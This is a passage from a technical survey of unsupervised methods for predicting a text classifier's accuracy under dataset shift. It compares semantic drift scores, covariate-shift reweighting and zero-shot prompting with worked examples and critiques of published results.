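# Semantic drift, covariate shift and zero-shot prompting as unsupervised baselines for predicting classifier accuracy under dataset shift

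## The task: predicting accuracy on data without labels

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a product review, or offensive or inoffensive for a tweet. Its developers train it on texts that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, on labelled texts held out of training. This accuracy figure applies to new texts only to the extent that they resemble the old ones, and they often differ. A company might train a classifier on reviews of kitchen appliances and use it on reviews of video games, or a moderation team might use a filter built on tweets from Detroit on tweets from Miami. Such a change between training and use is called dataset shift. Accuracy tends to fall under dataset shift, and without labels for the new texts, developers cannot measure the drop directly.

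Unsupervised accuracy estimation is the attempt to predict that accuracy anyway. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark for such methods, call it out-of-distribution performance prediction. The model whose accuracy is in question is the *base classifier*. The domain that supplied its labelled training data is the *source domain*, and the new domain, which has texts but no labels, is the *target domain*. In the set-up of Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, an estimator receives the finished classifier, labelled source examples from outside the training set, and unlabelled target examples. From these it has to estimate

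$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = P_T\big(f(x) = y\big),$$

the probability that the classifier $f$ gives a text $x$ from the target domain $T$ its true label $y$. "Unsupervised" refers to the target domain alone, then; source labels are welcome. The classifier itself stays fixed, since the aim is to learn how good it is and not to improve it.

The obvious alternative is to label some target texts and count the correct predictions. Garg and colleagues set this aside because labelling takes money and time, especially when the target domain keeps changing. In medicine, the experts may not be available. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a local hospital whose MRI scans follow a different protocol from the training scans. A model can fail there without anyone noticing, because there are no annotations to check its predictions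 against.

### Four things a user may want

The simplest task is to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data, such as whether it will label 80% or 65% of new reviews correctly. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs this kind of estimate, and sometimes more than one. If almost every case in a dataset belongs to one class, accuracy can approach 100% even when the model never finds the other class, so Li and colleagues also estimate measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model finds).

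Another user has one classifier and wants to rank fifteen cities by how accurate it will be in each. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, argue that this ranking is often more useful in practice, because it points to where the classifier will do worst before anyone labels any data there.

The reverse problem is to choose the best of several candidate classifiers for one target domain. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, treat this ranking of models as a separate task with separate experiments, and *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies it for chest X-ray models used at a new institution. Models can keep their ranking under a shift that sharply lowers their accuracy. Talwar (2026), in *Toward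 a Theory of Evaluability*, cites the best-known case, in which image classifiers scored noticeably lower on fresh test images than on the old benchmark but mostly kept their relative order.

Finally, a user may want a flag on single predictions, so that a person can check the doubtful ones.

An estimator can do well on one of these goals and badly on the other. Suppose the true accuracies in three domains are 85%, 80% and 75%. Predictions of 95%, 90% and 85% are each ten points too high but rank the domains correctly. Predictions of 79%, 80% and 81% are off by only four points on average but rank the domains in reverse order.

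The best method for predicting a classifier's overall accuracy may not be the best for identifying which of its predictions are wrong. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) compared two methods on a classifier whose accuracy on a sentence-inference task fell from 87.9% to 84.1% when it was moved from telephone transcripts to fiction. The first method combined three scores for how far the new texts differ from the training texts in vocabulary, sentence structure and word sense. Its accuracy estimate was off by 0.9 points, but it scored a correct prediction better than a wrong one only 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The second method measured distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents a text, taken from the trained classifier. Its accuracy estimate was off by 7.2 points, but it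 scored the correct prediction better 70% of the time. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern across their other domains and datasets.

### Kinds of shift

Write $p_S$ and $p_T$ for probabilities in the source and target domains. Under *covariate shift* the inputs change in frequency, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same:

$$p_T(x) \neq p_S(x), \qquad p_T(y \mid x) = p_S(y \mid x).$$

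A site that starts to attract longer reviews is an example, provided that a review of given wording is as likely to be positive as before. Under *label shift* the classes change in frequency and the inputs within each class stay the same:

$$p_T(y) \neq p_S(y), \qquad p_T(x \mid y) = p_S(x \mid y).$$

A faulty batch of products does this. Negative reviews become more common, but they read as negative reviews always did. *Concept shift* is a change in the link between text and label,

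$$p_T(y \mid x) \neq p_S(y \mid x),$$

so that the same input now carries a different label, or a different probability of one. "Sick" in a review of a skateboard is praise.

The last two definitions overlap because label shift usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ too. When negative reviews become more common, for example, a lukewarm review becomes more likely to be negative. Under label shift, however, the new class frequencies explain the whole change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore recommends testing for label shift first, and for concept shift only if that test finds nothing. It also suggests comparing the inputs within each class, which requires target labels, because their distribution changes under concept shift but not under label shift.

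*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. It also reports an existing criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a model in which one kind of shift follows the other.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose we test a review classifier on 1,000 labelled source reviews from outside its training set. It does well on short reviews and less well on long ones, which make up most of the target domain.

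| Length | Source reviews | Classified correctly | Source accuracy | Share of target reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 760 | 95% | 40% |
| Long | 200 | 140 | 70% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100% |

The 90% is clearly the wrong forecast, because the mix of lengths has changed. If the classifier's accuracy at each length is the same as before, its target accuracy is

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = 0.80.$$

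But suppose that long reviews have changed their meaning. Customers in the new domain who write out a long list of faults often give a good rating all the same, and the classifier, which learned to read such lists as complaints, gets only half of the long reviews right. Then

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.50 = 0.68.$$

The two cases have the same unlabelled texts, the same classifier labels and confidence, and the same 1,000 source reviews. Any procedure that uses only these materials must therefore give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, and that estimate must be wrong by at least six points in one of them. Collecting a million more unlabelled reviews would not help, because it would only confirm that 60% of them are long.

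The general form of the argument is short. Target accuracy is an average over inputs,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f) = \sum_x p_T(x)\, P_T\big(y = f(x) \mid x\big),$$

and unlabelled target data determine the first factor in each term but say nothing of the second. In the example, even someone who trusts the 95% on short reviews and knows nothing about the long ones can conclude only that target accuracy lies between 38% and 98%.

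Garg and colleagues proved in 2022 that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be identified if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift determine a single $p_T(y \mid x)$. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target domain. Choi (2026) notes in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* that source labels and target inputs cannot identify an arbitrary target distribution, and that no amount of such data can distinguish two candidate shifts that produce the same inputs. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem about prediction sets, which contain every plausible label instead of one. The theorem concerns the cut-offs for including a label rather than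 accuracy, but its construction, like the review example, uses two target domains with identical inputs whose hidden labels differ in one region. In their simulation of such domains, the two label-free outputs matched in all 180 pairs.

A bound from learning theory shows where the missing information sits. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in a standard form:

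$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{discrepancy} + \lambda.$$

The discrepancy compares the inputs of the two domains and can be estimated from unlabelled data. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single rule from a chosen class achieves on both domains, and estimating it generally requires target labels. In the review example, the source error and the discrepancy are the same whether the true accuracy is 80% or 68%, so only $\lambda$ can differ.

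Monitoring tools have the same limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that its monitoring measures did not change at all under concept shifts that did not change the inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) present an alarm for classifiers of tabular data. They define a new batch as in-distribution when its inputs come from the same distribution as before. By that definition, a concept shift that does not change the inputs does not count as a shift, however much it affects accuracy.

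Even without concept shift in this narrow sense, covariate shift and label shift can fit the same data and imply different accuracies. Suppose half of the source reviews are positive, and the word "great" occurs in 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones. In the target domain it occurs in 68% of all reviews. Under label shift, 80% of the target reviews must be positive, since $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Under covariate shift, a review with "great" in it is still positive 80% of the time and one without it 20% of the time, so 60.8% of the target reviews are positive. A classifier that calls every review positive is therefore 80% accurate under label shift and 60.8% accurate under covariate shift.

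Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and conclude that no single method can be right under both shifts. They also claim that every classifier's accuracy differs between the two shifts, which is slightly too strong. A classifier that uses only the word "great" is 80% accurate under both. In their own example, the two accuracies can also be equal, when the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves. Their conclusion still holds, because a user cannot count on the accuracies being equal.

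So the choice of assumption has to be based on knowledge of the two domains. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which assumes covariate shift to estimate target error, acknowledges that observable data cannot directly test that assumption.

### The baselines and the error model

Every estimator fills the gap with some assumption. Three simple ones serve as baselines, the methods that a more elaborate one has to beat.

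Chang and colleagues use *semantic drift* to mean a score of how far the words in a text depart from their use in the source data. A regression fitted on labelled source examples converts these scores into a predicted accuracy. Rammouz and colleagues use the same term for a different measure, the *label-text score*, which is how similar the embedding of the predicted label's name is to the embeddings of the candidate labels.

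The *covariate-shift* baseline recomputes source accuracy after giving each labelled source example an importance weight, which is how frequent its input is in the target domain relative to the source. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both domains, the weighted source error equals the target error. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) uses this identity to choose between models without target labels.

In *zero-shot prompting*, a large language model receives the target texts with an instruction and no labelled examples. In Rammouz and colleagues' version, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labels the texts itself, and its average confidence in those labels is the estimate of the base classifier's accuracy.

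An *error model* is a second model that predicts whether a given prediction by the base classifier is wrong. It is trained on or prompted with examples of the base classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. The estimated accuracy is the share of target texts on which the error model predicts no error.

The table below shows what each of these uses and adds a row for estimates from the base classifier's own confidence. An estimator that uses neither the base classifier's predictions nor its record on source data gives every classifier the same estimate, so zero-shot prompting in the form above cannot rank models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) objects that most estimators draw all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions a shift may have biased, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence.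 That can help, but the argument from the review example still applies, because the language model receives the same long reviews in both cases and gives the same answer. That answer depends on a further assumption, learned in training, about what long reviews mean.

| Estimator | Target inputs | Base predictions on target | Base confidences on target | Source labels | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
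| Semantic drift with regression | Yes | No | No | Yes, to fit the regression | Yes, a pretrained language model's embeddings |
| Label-text score | Only through the predicted label | Yes | No | No | Yes, embeddings of the label names |
| Covariate-shift reweighting | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not required |
| Base classifier's own confidence | Only through the classifier | Only through the confidences | Yes | Usually, for calibration | No |
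| Zero-shot prompting | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, the language model's training |
| Error model | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes, as hits and misses | Yes, if it starts from a pretrained model |

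## Semantic drift and other similarity scores

Drift scores measure how far a text, or a set of texts, lies from the source data. They are used to estimate accuracy because classifiers are expected to make more mistakes on texts unlike their training data. Converting a drift score into an accuracy estimate requires labelled data, since a distance of 0.3 between kitchen reviews and video-game reviews might correspond to a drop in accuracy of one point or ten.

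### Distances between whole domains

The traditional scores compare word frequencies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the word distributions of two domains and $M$ is the average of the two, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac12 \sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

It is 0 when both domains use every word equally often, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when they have no words in common. "Broken" and "faulty" count as entirely different words. Embedding distances reduce this problem, because language models tend to give similar embeddings to words with similar meanings. The usual choice is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *Domain Divergences* (2020) compared 12 measures over 130 transfers between domains, in sentiment analysis and two word-labelling tasks. Measures based on contextual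 embeddings, which depend on the sentence around a word, predicted performance drops better than measures based on word frequencies, though the latter were still reliable.

Another way to measure distance is to train a classifier to tell the two domains apart. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, computed the "proxy A-distance" from the error rate $\varepsilon$ of such a domain classifier:

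$$\mathrm{PAD} = 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

PAD ranges from 0, when the domain classifier performs at chance (a 50% error rate), to 1, when it makes no errors. But two domains can be easy to tell apart for reasons that do not affect the task, such as a product name in every header. Elsahar and Gallé therefore added a variant, PAD*, in which the domain classifier receives the output of the base classifier's last internal layer instead of the text. They hoped that training on the task would remove most of the irrelevant differences from that output.

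To convert distances into accuracy drops, they needed labels from several domains. They trained a classifier on one domain, measured the distance to each of the other labelled domains and the true accuracy drop there, and fitted a straight line to these points. The line then predicts the drop on a new, unlabelled domain from its distance. Their sentiment data covered 23 domains, which make 506 ordered pairs. On this data, predictions were off by an average of 2.51 points with PAD and 2.15 with PAD*, compared with 5.2 when always guessing the average drop. The largest error was 4.6 points with PAD* and 12.8 with the average guess. On part-of-speech tagging, the average guess was off by only 1.06 points. PAD* reduced this to 0.89, but PAD did worse than the guess, at 1.24.

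Elsahar and Gallé then made the irrelevant differences as large as possible by starting every review with a tag that marked it as source or target. The tag has no bearing on sentiment, but it let the domain classifier separate every pair perfectly, so PAD was 1 for all domains. When all the distances are equal, a fitted line can only predict the average drop, so PAD's error was 4.35 points, the same as that of the average guess. PAD* did no better, at 4.60, although it performed better when the base classifier had more layers, perhaps because the higher layers had learned to ignore the tag.

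### Drift scores for a single text

Few users have labels in several domains. Chang and colleagues need only one labelled source domain because they score individual texts instead of whole domains. That domain provides thousands of data points for a regression, each pairing a text's drift score with whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

They use three scores. *Vocabulary drift* measures how rare a text's words are in the source training data. Let $C(x)$ be the content words of text $x$ (its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, without very common words), and $P_S(w)$ the share of word $w$ among all content words in the source. Then

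$$\mathrm{voc}(x) = -\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{w \in C(x)} \log P_S(w).$$

A word that makes up 1% of the source's content words contributes 4.6 to the sum, and one that makes up 0.001% contributes 11.5. An implementation has to give words missing from the source a small frequency, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

*Structural drift* does the same for grammar. A tagger replaces each word by its part of speech, $t_i$, and a simple model trained on the source's tag sequences predicts each tag from the four before it:

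$$\mathrm{str}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \log P_S(t_i \mid t_{i-4},\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

"Yesterday I dropped it" and "Recently she sold them" have the same tags and so the same structural drift. Both formulas in the paper lack the minus sign that a cross-entropy requires, but this doesn't affect the final estimate because the regression coefficients change sign to compensate.

*Semantic drift* is the average distance between a word's use in the new text and its uses in the source. For a text in which each content word occurs once,

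$$\mathrm{sem}(x) = \frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{w \in C(x)} \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{j=1}^{n_w}\Big(1 - \cos(e_{w,x},\, e_{w,j})\Big),$$

where $e_{w,x}$ is the embedding of $w$ in the new text and $e_{w,1},\dots,e_{w,n_w}$ are its embeddings at each of its $n_w$ occurrences in the source. The embeddings come from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, before any training on the task. If the source reviews use "sick" only of illness, a skateboard review that uses it as praise gets a high score. Comparing each word only with itself keeps changes in vocabulary and grammar mostly out of the score, though not completely: across the datasets, the correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.50.

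The computation is cheaper than the formula suggests. An average of cosines equals a single dot product, so that

$$\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{j}\cos(e_{w,x}, e_{w,j}) = \frac{e_{w,x}}{\lVert e_{w,x}\rVert}\cdot m_w, \qquad m_w = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_j \frac{e_{w,j}}{\lVert e_{w,j}\rVert}.$$

One stored vector per word, $m_w$, therefore replaces all the source occurrences.

However, averaging can give the same score to a word used in a familiar sense and a word used in a new one. Suppose half of the source uses of "sick" mean ill, half mean excellent, and the embeddings of the two senses are at right angles. A new review that uses "sick" to mean ill is then at distance 0 from half of the source uses and 1 from the other half, which averages to 0.5. A word with only one sense in the source also gets 0.5 if its new use is at an angle of 60 degrees to the old one. The classifier was trained on many examples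 of "sick" meaning ill, but the other word's new sense may be completely unfamiliar to it.

### From drift to an accuracy estimate

The base classifier labels source examples that were not in its training set, and comparison with their true labels marks each prediction as correct or wrong. A logistic regression then relates correctness to drift:

$$\hat p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{voc}(x) + \beta_2\,\mathrm{str}(x) + \beta_3\,\mathrm{sem}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

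For semantic drift alone, the regression has just one score and two coefficients. The estimate of target accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the $n$ target texts:

$$\hat A_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p(x_i).$$

If the fitted curve for a single drift score $d$ is $\sigma(4 - 0.5d)$, a text with a score of 4 has an 88% chance of being classified correctly, and a text with a score of 6 has a 73% chance. If half of the target texts score 4 and half score 6, the estimated accuracy is about 81%.

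This estimate requires source labels twice, to train the base classifier and to mark which of its predictions are correct for the regression. The regression is trained on these marks to predict whether the classifier is right, so it meets the definition of an error model, though a very small one with only three numeric inputs. It does not use the label that the base classifier gave to a target text, so a label that looks wrong does not lower the estimate.

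For the average to be right in general, texts with the same drift score must be equally likely to receive a correct label in both domains:

$$P_T\big(f(x)=y \mid d(x)=s\big) = P_S\big(f(x)=y \mid d(x)=s\big) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

Covariate shift does not guarantee this. It keeps $p(y \mid x)$ the same for each individual text, but very different texts can share a score. Suppose that sarcastic complaints and technical descriptions both use rare words and both have a vocabulary drift of 9. The classifier gets 50% of the sarcastic texts right and 90% of the technical ones. In the source domain the two kinds are equally common, so the regression learns that a score of 9 means 70% accuracy. In the target domain, nine out of ten texts with that score are sarcastic. The true accuracy at a score of 9 is then

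$$0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.54,$$

but the regression still predicts 70%. No text has changed its meaning or its label, so covariate shift holds exactly.

Covariate shift alone is thus not enough for the drift assumption to hold. The mix of texts within each score must also stay the same, or change in a way that happens not to matter. The assumption could also hold without covariate shift if changes in the labels cancelled out at every score, but nobody could rely on that. Reweighting with importance weights can avoid this loss if it keeps sarcastic and technical texts apart.

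The logistic curve also assumes that the relationship between score and accuracy keeps the same form outside the range of the source scores. If those scores lie between 3 and 5, the source examples provide little evidence about accuracy at 8. The curve $\sigma(4 - 0.5d)$ predicts 50% there, but another curve might fit the source examples equally well and predict 75%. This uncertainty matters most when the target domain is far from the source, which is also when the user most needs an estimate.

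### The tests and their results

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on English texts and tested them in three settings. The first used Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, each treated as a domain. The second used Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015, divided by year, with each classifier tested only on later years. The third used MultiNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with five training domains and ten test domains, such as telephone conversations and government documents.

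They measured error as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between estimated and true accuracy. They reported it as a percentage of the RMSE they would get by assuming that accuracy on the target domain is the same as on the source. Lower is better, and 100% means no improvement on that assumption. For single predictions they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

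| Score used in the regression | Error, product categories | Error, review years | Error, MultiNLI | AUC on target texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy stays the same) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 98.4% | 106.2% | 118.8% | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Embedding distance, before fine-tuning | 93.6% | 91.8% | 107.5% | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Vocabulary drift over all words | 71.4% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 0.51 to 0.56 |
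| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% | 81.5% | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% | 80.6% | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% | 79.1% | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| All three drift scores | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| Embedding distance, after fine-tuning | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% | 0.68 to 0.83 |

Semantic drift alone removed about two fifths of the error across product categories and a fifth on MultiNLI, but across years it was worse than assuming no change. The three scores together beat that assumption in all three settings. So did an older measure, vocabulary drift over all words instead of content words alone, but it removed only about 3% of the error on the yearly data and on MultiNLI. The three scores' combined result is a little fragile. Across years, each score alone had a larger error than assuming no change, but together they reduced the error to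 84.8% of that baseline. Combining older measures, embedding distance and two measures of word frequency, raised the error to 142.1%, although none of them exceeded 106.2% alone. When only source examples are available for fitting, adding a score can evidently help or harm the forecast for later years.

The percentages also don't show how little accuracy changed. It fell by an average of 1.04 points across product categories, 0.20 points across years and 1.83 points on MultiNLI, and in many cases it rose. These averages and the standard deviations that Chang and colleagues report (1.02, 0.57 and 2.91 points) imply that the forecast of no change had an RMSE of about 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The three drift scores reduced these errors to roughly 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points.

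On the yearly data, the gain was about a tenth of a point. Each year's test set had 5,000 reviews. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on a sample of that size has a standard error of 0.4 points, so much of the apparent change between years may be chance. None of these tests shows how well the regression predicts a drop of ten or twenty points. The results for semantic drift may also be somewhat optimistic, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because the embeddings came from the same pretrained RoBERTa that they fine-tuned into the base classifiers. A user with a different classifier would not have that match.

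#### Good rankings with bad estimates

The distance between embeddings taken from the fine-tuned classifier had by far the best AUC in every setting, yet across years its accuracy estimates had more than twice the error of assuming no change. These results are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if the classifier has a 95% chance of being right on one text and an 80% chance on another, its expected accuracy is 87.5%. Subtracting 1 from both forecasts on the log-odds scale, the scale on which a logistic regression adds its terms, lowers them to 87.5% and 59.5%. The order and the AUC are unchanged, but the estimated accuracy is now 73.5%.

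Something like this probably happens after fine-tuning. Training on the source domain changes the embeddings of source texts, and texts from other domains may all end up farther away, including those the classifier labels correctly. The regression was fitted to source texts, where greater distance goes with more mistakes, so it lowers all its accuracy predictions. Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation: the relative distances are still informative after fine-tuning, but the raw distances no longer match the true accuracies.

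A method can also estimate accuracy well but rank texts poorly. Assuming no change in accuracy gives every text the same probability, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, but its accuracy estimate is hard to beat when the true drop is 0.20 points. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuned distances for ranking or flagging texts and their three drift scores for estimating accuracy. The drift scores also do not require access to a classifier's internal layers, which companies that sell access to a model often do not provide.

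### The label-text score

The label-text score, which Rammouz and colleagues call "Semantic Drift", compares only the embeddings of label names, such as "positive". Writing $\hat y_i$ for the predicted label of text $i$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of candidate labels, the score for one text and the estimate for a domain $d$ with $N_d$ texts are

$$s_i = \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \cos(e_{\hat y_i}, e_y), \qquad \hat A_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} s_i.$$

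The embeddings come from SBERT, a model that turns sentences or short phrases into vectors.

As printed, this formula gives every domain an estimated accuracy of 100%. A classifier chooses its prediction from the candidate labels, so $\hat y_i$ is a member of $\mathcal{Y}$. The maximum therefore includes the cosine between the predicted label's embedding and itself, which is 1, the highest possible value, so every text scores 1. Spearman correlation is undefined when all the estimates are identical, but Rammouz and colleagues report correlations from -0.283 to 0.641, so they must have computed something other than the printed formula.

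Their text describes the score as the proximity between "predicted and reference label texts". If the reference label is the true one, the score needs labels from the target domain and is no longer a label-free baseline. That reading also has trouble with the published numbers. One of the two datasets consists of tweets with only two labels, offensive and not offensive. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two label names. A correct prediction then scores 1 and a wrong one scores $c$, so for a classifier with accuracy $A$ the domain average is

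$$A + (1-A)\,c.$$

Since $c$ is less than 1, this average rises whenever the accuracy rises. It would rank the cities perfectly, with a correlation of 1, but the reported average correlation for the tweets is 0.042.

Leaving the predicted label out of the maximum does not fix the formula either. With two labels, every prediction then scores $c$, so all the cities tie again. Scores could vary if a language model serving as the base classifier sometimes answered with something outside the list, despite being prompted to reply only with one of the labels. The score would then partly measure how well the model followed the answer format. Scores could also vary if the tweet or review itself was embedded and compared with the label names, or because of rounding errors in cosines that should equal 1. The code used for the experiments would show which explanation is correct.

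Rammouz and colleagues suggest that this baseline did relatively well on product reviews because it relies on shallow cues from words or confidence, but the printed formula uses neither kind of cue. Until it is clear what they computed, its results are not evidence about the label-text score, and certainly not about the drift in word meaning that Chang and colleagues measured.

### Newer tests of similarity scores

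More recent studies have tested the broader expectation that performance falls as data become less similar to the training data. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) provide the most direct support in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. They took questions about Wikipedia passages and replaced the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only versions that still contained the answer. This changed the wording while keeping the topic and question fixed. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the passage. They then measured how similar each version was to text from the same article in a language model's training data.

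Across eight language models and six sets of questions, accuracy generally fell as similarity fell, with an average correlation of 0.684. One model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, answered 71.1% of yes/no questions correctly when similarity was between 0.9 and 1.0 and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. People's accuracy did not consistently fall on the same kinds of edited passages, which suggests that the edits had not simply made the passages worse. But the relation was much weaker on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, so the same loss of similarity can reduce accuracy by very different amounts on different tasks. The correlations are also between averages over ten similarity ranges, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. A similarity score would predict success on a single question much less well.

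*TabMF* (2026) reports an even closer relation for tabular data. Over nine prediction tasks, the distance between embeddings of the original and the shifted dataset had a Spearman correlation of 0.933 with the average drop in accuracy, and another version of the method reached 0.917. This is the smallest possible difference between two unequal Spearman correlations with nine tasks and no ties, and *TabMF* does not treat it as evidence that either version is better. Nine tasks are also too few to show that a correlation this high would hold elsewhere.

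Results for transfer between languages are less encouraging. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested five similarity measures on African languages. Their average correlations with performance were between 0.13 and 0.50 on word-labelling tasks in formal text, and between 0.05 and 0.29 on the sentiment of tweets. The measures also disagreed with each other. Two that both use cosines between embeddings had a correlation of -0.72 with each other, so switching between them could largely reverse the ranking of languages.

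A correlation pooled over several source domains may also have little to do with similarity. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) studied 72 language pairs and found that performance in the target language correlated strongly with performance in the source language (0.49 to 0.86 for four models). If the languages with better source results are also more similar to the targets, similarity will seem to predict transfer even when it has no effect. After the study controlled for source performance, structural similarity still predicted transfer for some of the models, but the relatedness of the languages did not. This problem does not arise when ranking target domains for a single classifier, because source performance is the same for all of them, but a correlation reported in a pooled study may not appear in such a ranking.

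Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that a distance can fail to predict how a shift affects forecast error. They tested two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the forecasts were as good or better after the shift. In one dataset, the shift to weekends had the lowest of the three severity scores but raised forecast error by up to 29%.

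Their explanation is a short proof. Both models standardise their input, which means that they subtract the mean of the recent readings and divide by the standard deviation, make a forecast, and then undo the standardisation. If $f$ is such a model, then for any $a > 0$ and any $b$,

$$f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.$$

If every traffic reading, past and future, rises by $b$, the forecasts rise by $b$ too and the errors stay the same. But the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other, is $|b|$ and can be arbitrarily large. The distance counts a change that the model removes before it makes a forecast. PAD similarly counted the tags in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment, and any score that treats "GREAT" and "great" as different words would count changes in capitalization even if the text classifier ignores them.

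Bishi and colleagues also list earlier studies of images and tabular data in which distances between distributions predicted performance poorly. One time-series study they cite found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and model loss across datasets, but they point out that this does not show whether the distance can rank the conditions within one deployment.

One remedy is to measure distance in terms of what the classifier uses. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2024), in *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport*, did this for image classifiers. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the examples of one domain with those of another, given a cost for each pair. For a source example $(x_S, y_S)$ and an unlabelled target example $x_T$, their cost is

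$$\lVert g(x_S) - g(x_T)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert y_S - h(g(x_T))\rVert_2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the classifier's internal representation of an image and $h(g(x))$ is its list of class probabilities. The label $y_S$ is a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A target image is thus far from a source image if the classifier represents them differently or gives the target image a different label. An uncertain prediction also raises the cost, because its probabilities are far from every such vector.

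Across unseen domains in two image datasets, this distance had an average correlation of -0.86 with accuracy, compared with -0.36 for the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. The correlation was weaker, at -0.51, for choosing between model architectures on a given domain. The predicted labels can be wrong, and under concept shift the classifier may assign wrong labels with high confidence. The distance is also not measured in points of accuracy, so estimating accuracy from it would again require a regression on labelled domains.

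Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) fitted such regressions for text summarisation in *DA-Pred*. They built pairs from 14 datasets and predicted the change in a combined quality score from similarity measures and the known quality on the source dataset. A ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) explained 41% of the variance with word-based measures alone, and 92% with embedding similarity and quality scores from language models added. The average error fell only from 0.04 to 0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1. Better similarity scores don't account for the whole gap between 41% and 92%, because the word-based regression predicted a different quantity, a quality measure based only on word overlap. The same 14 datasets also recur in many pairs, so unless Afzal and colleagues kept each dataset's pairs together, their cross-validation may have tested the regression partly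 on datasets used to fit it. Errors on a truly new domain are likely to be larger.

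## Covariate shift: reweighting the labelled source data

Reweighting estimates accuracy without the regression on labelled data that a similarity score needs. It starts from the base classifier's accuracy on labelled source texts and changes only how much each text counts. If long reviews are three times as common in the target domain as in the source, each labelled long review counts three times.

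This baseline often goes by the name "covariate shift", which strictly belongs to the assumption behind it. A drift score on the inputs can go by that name too. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, compute one such score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence

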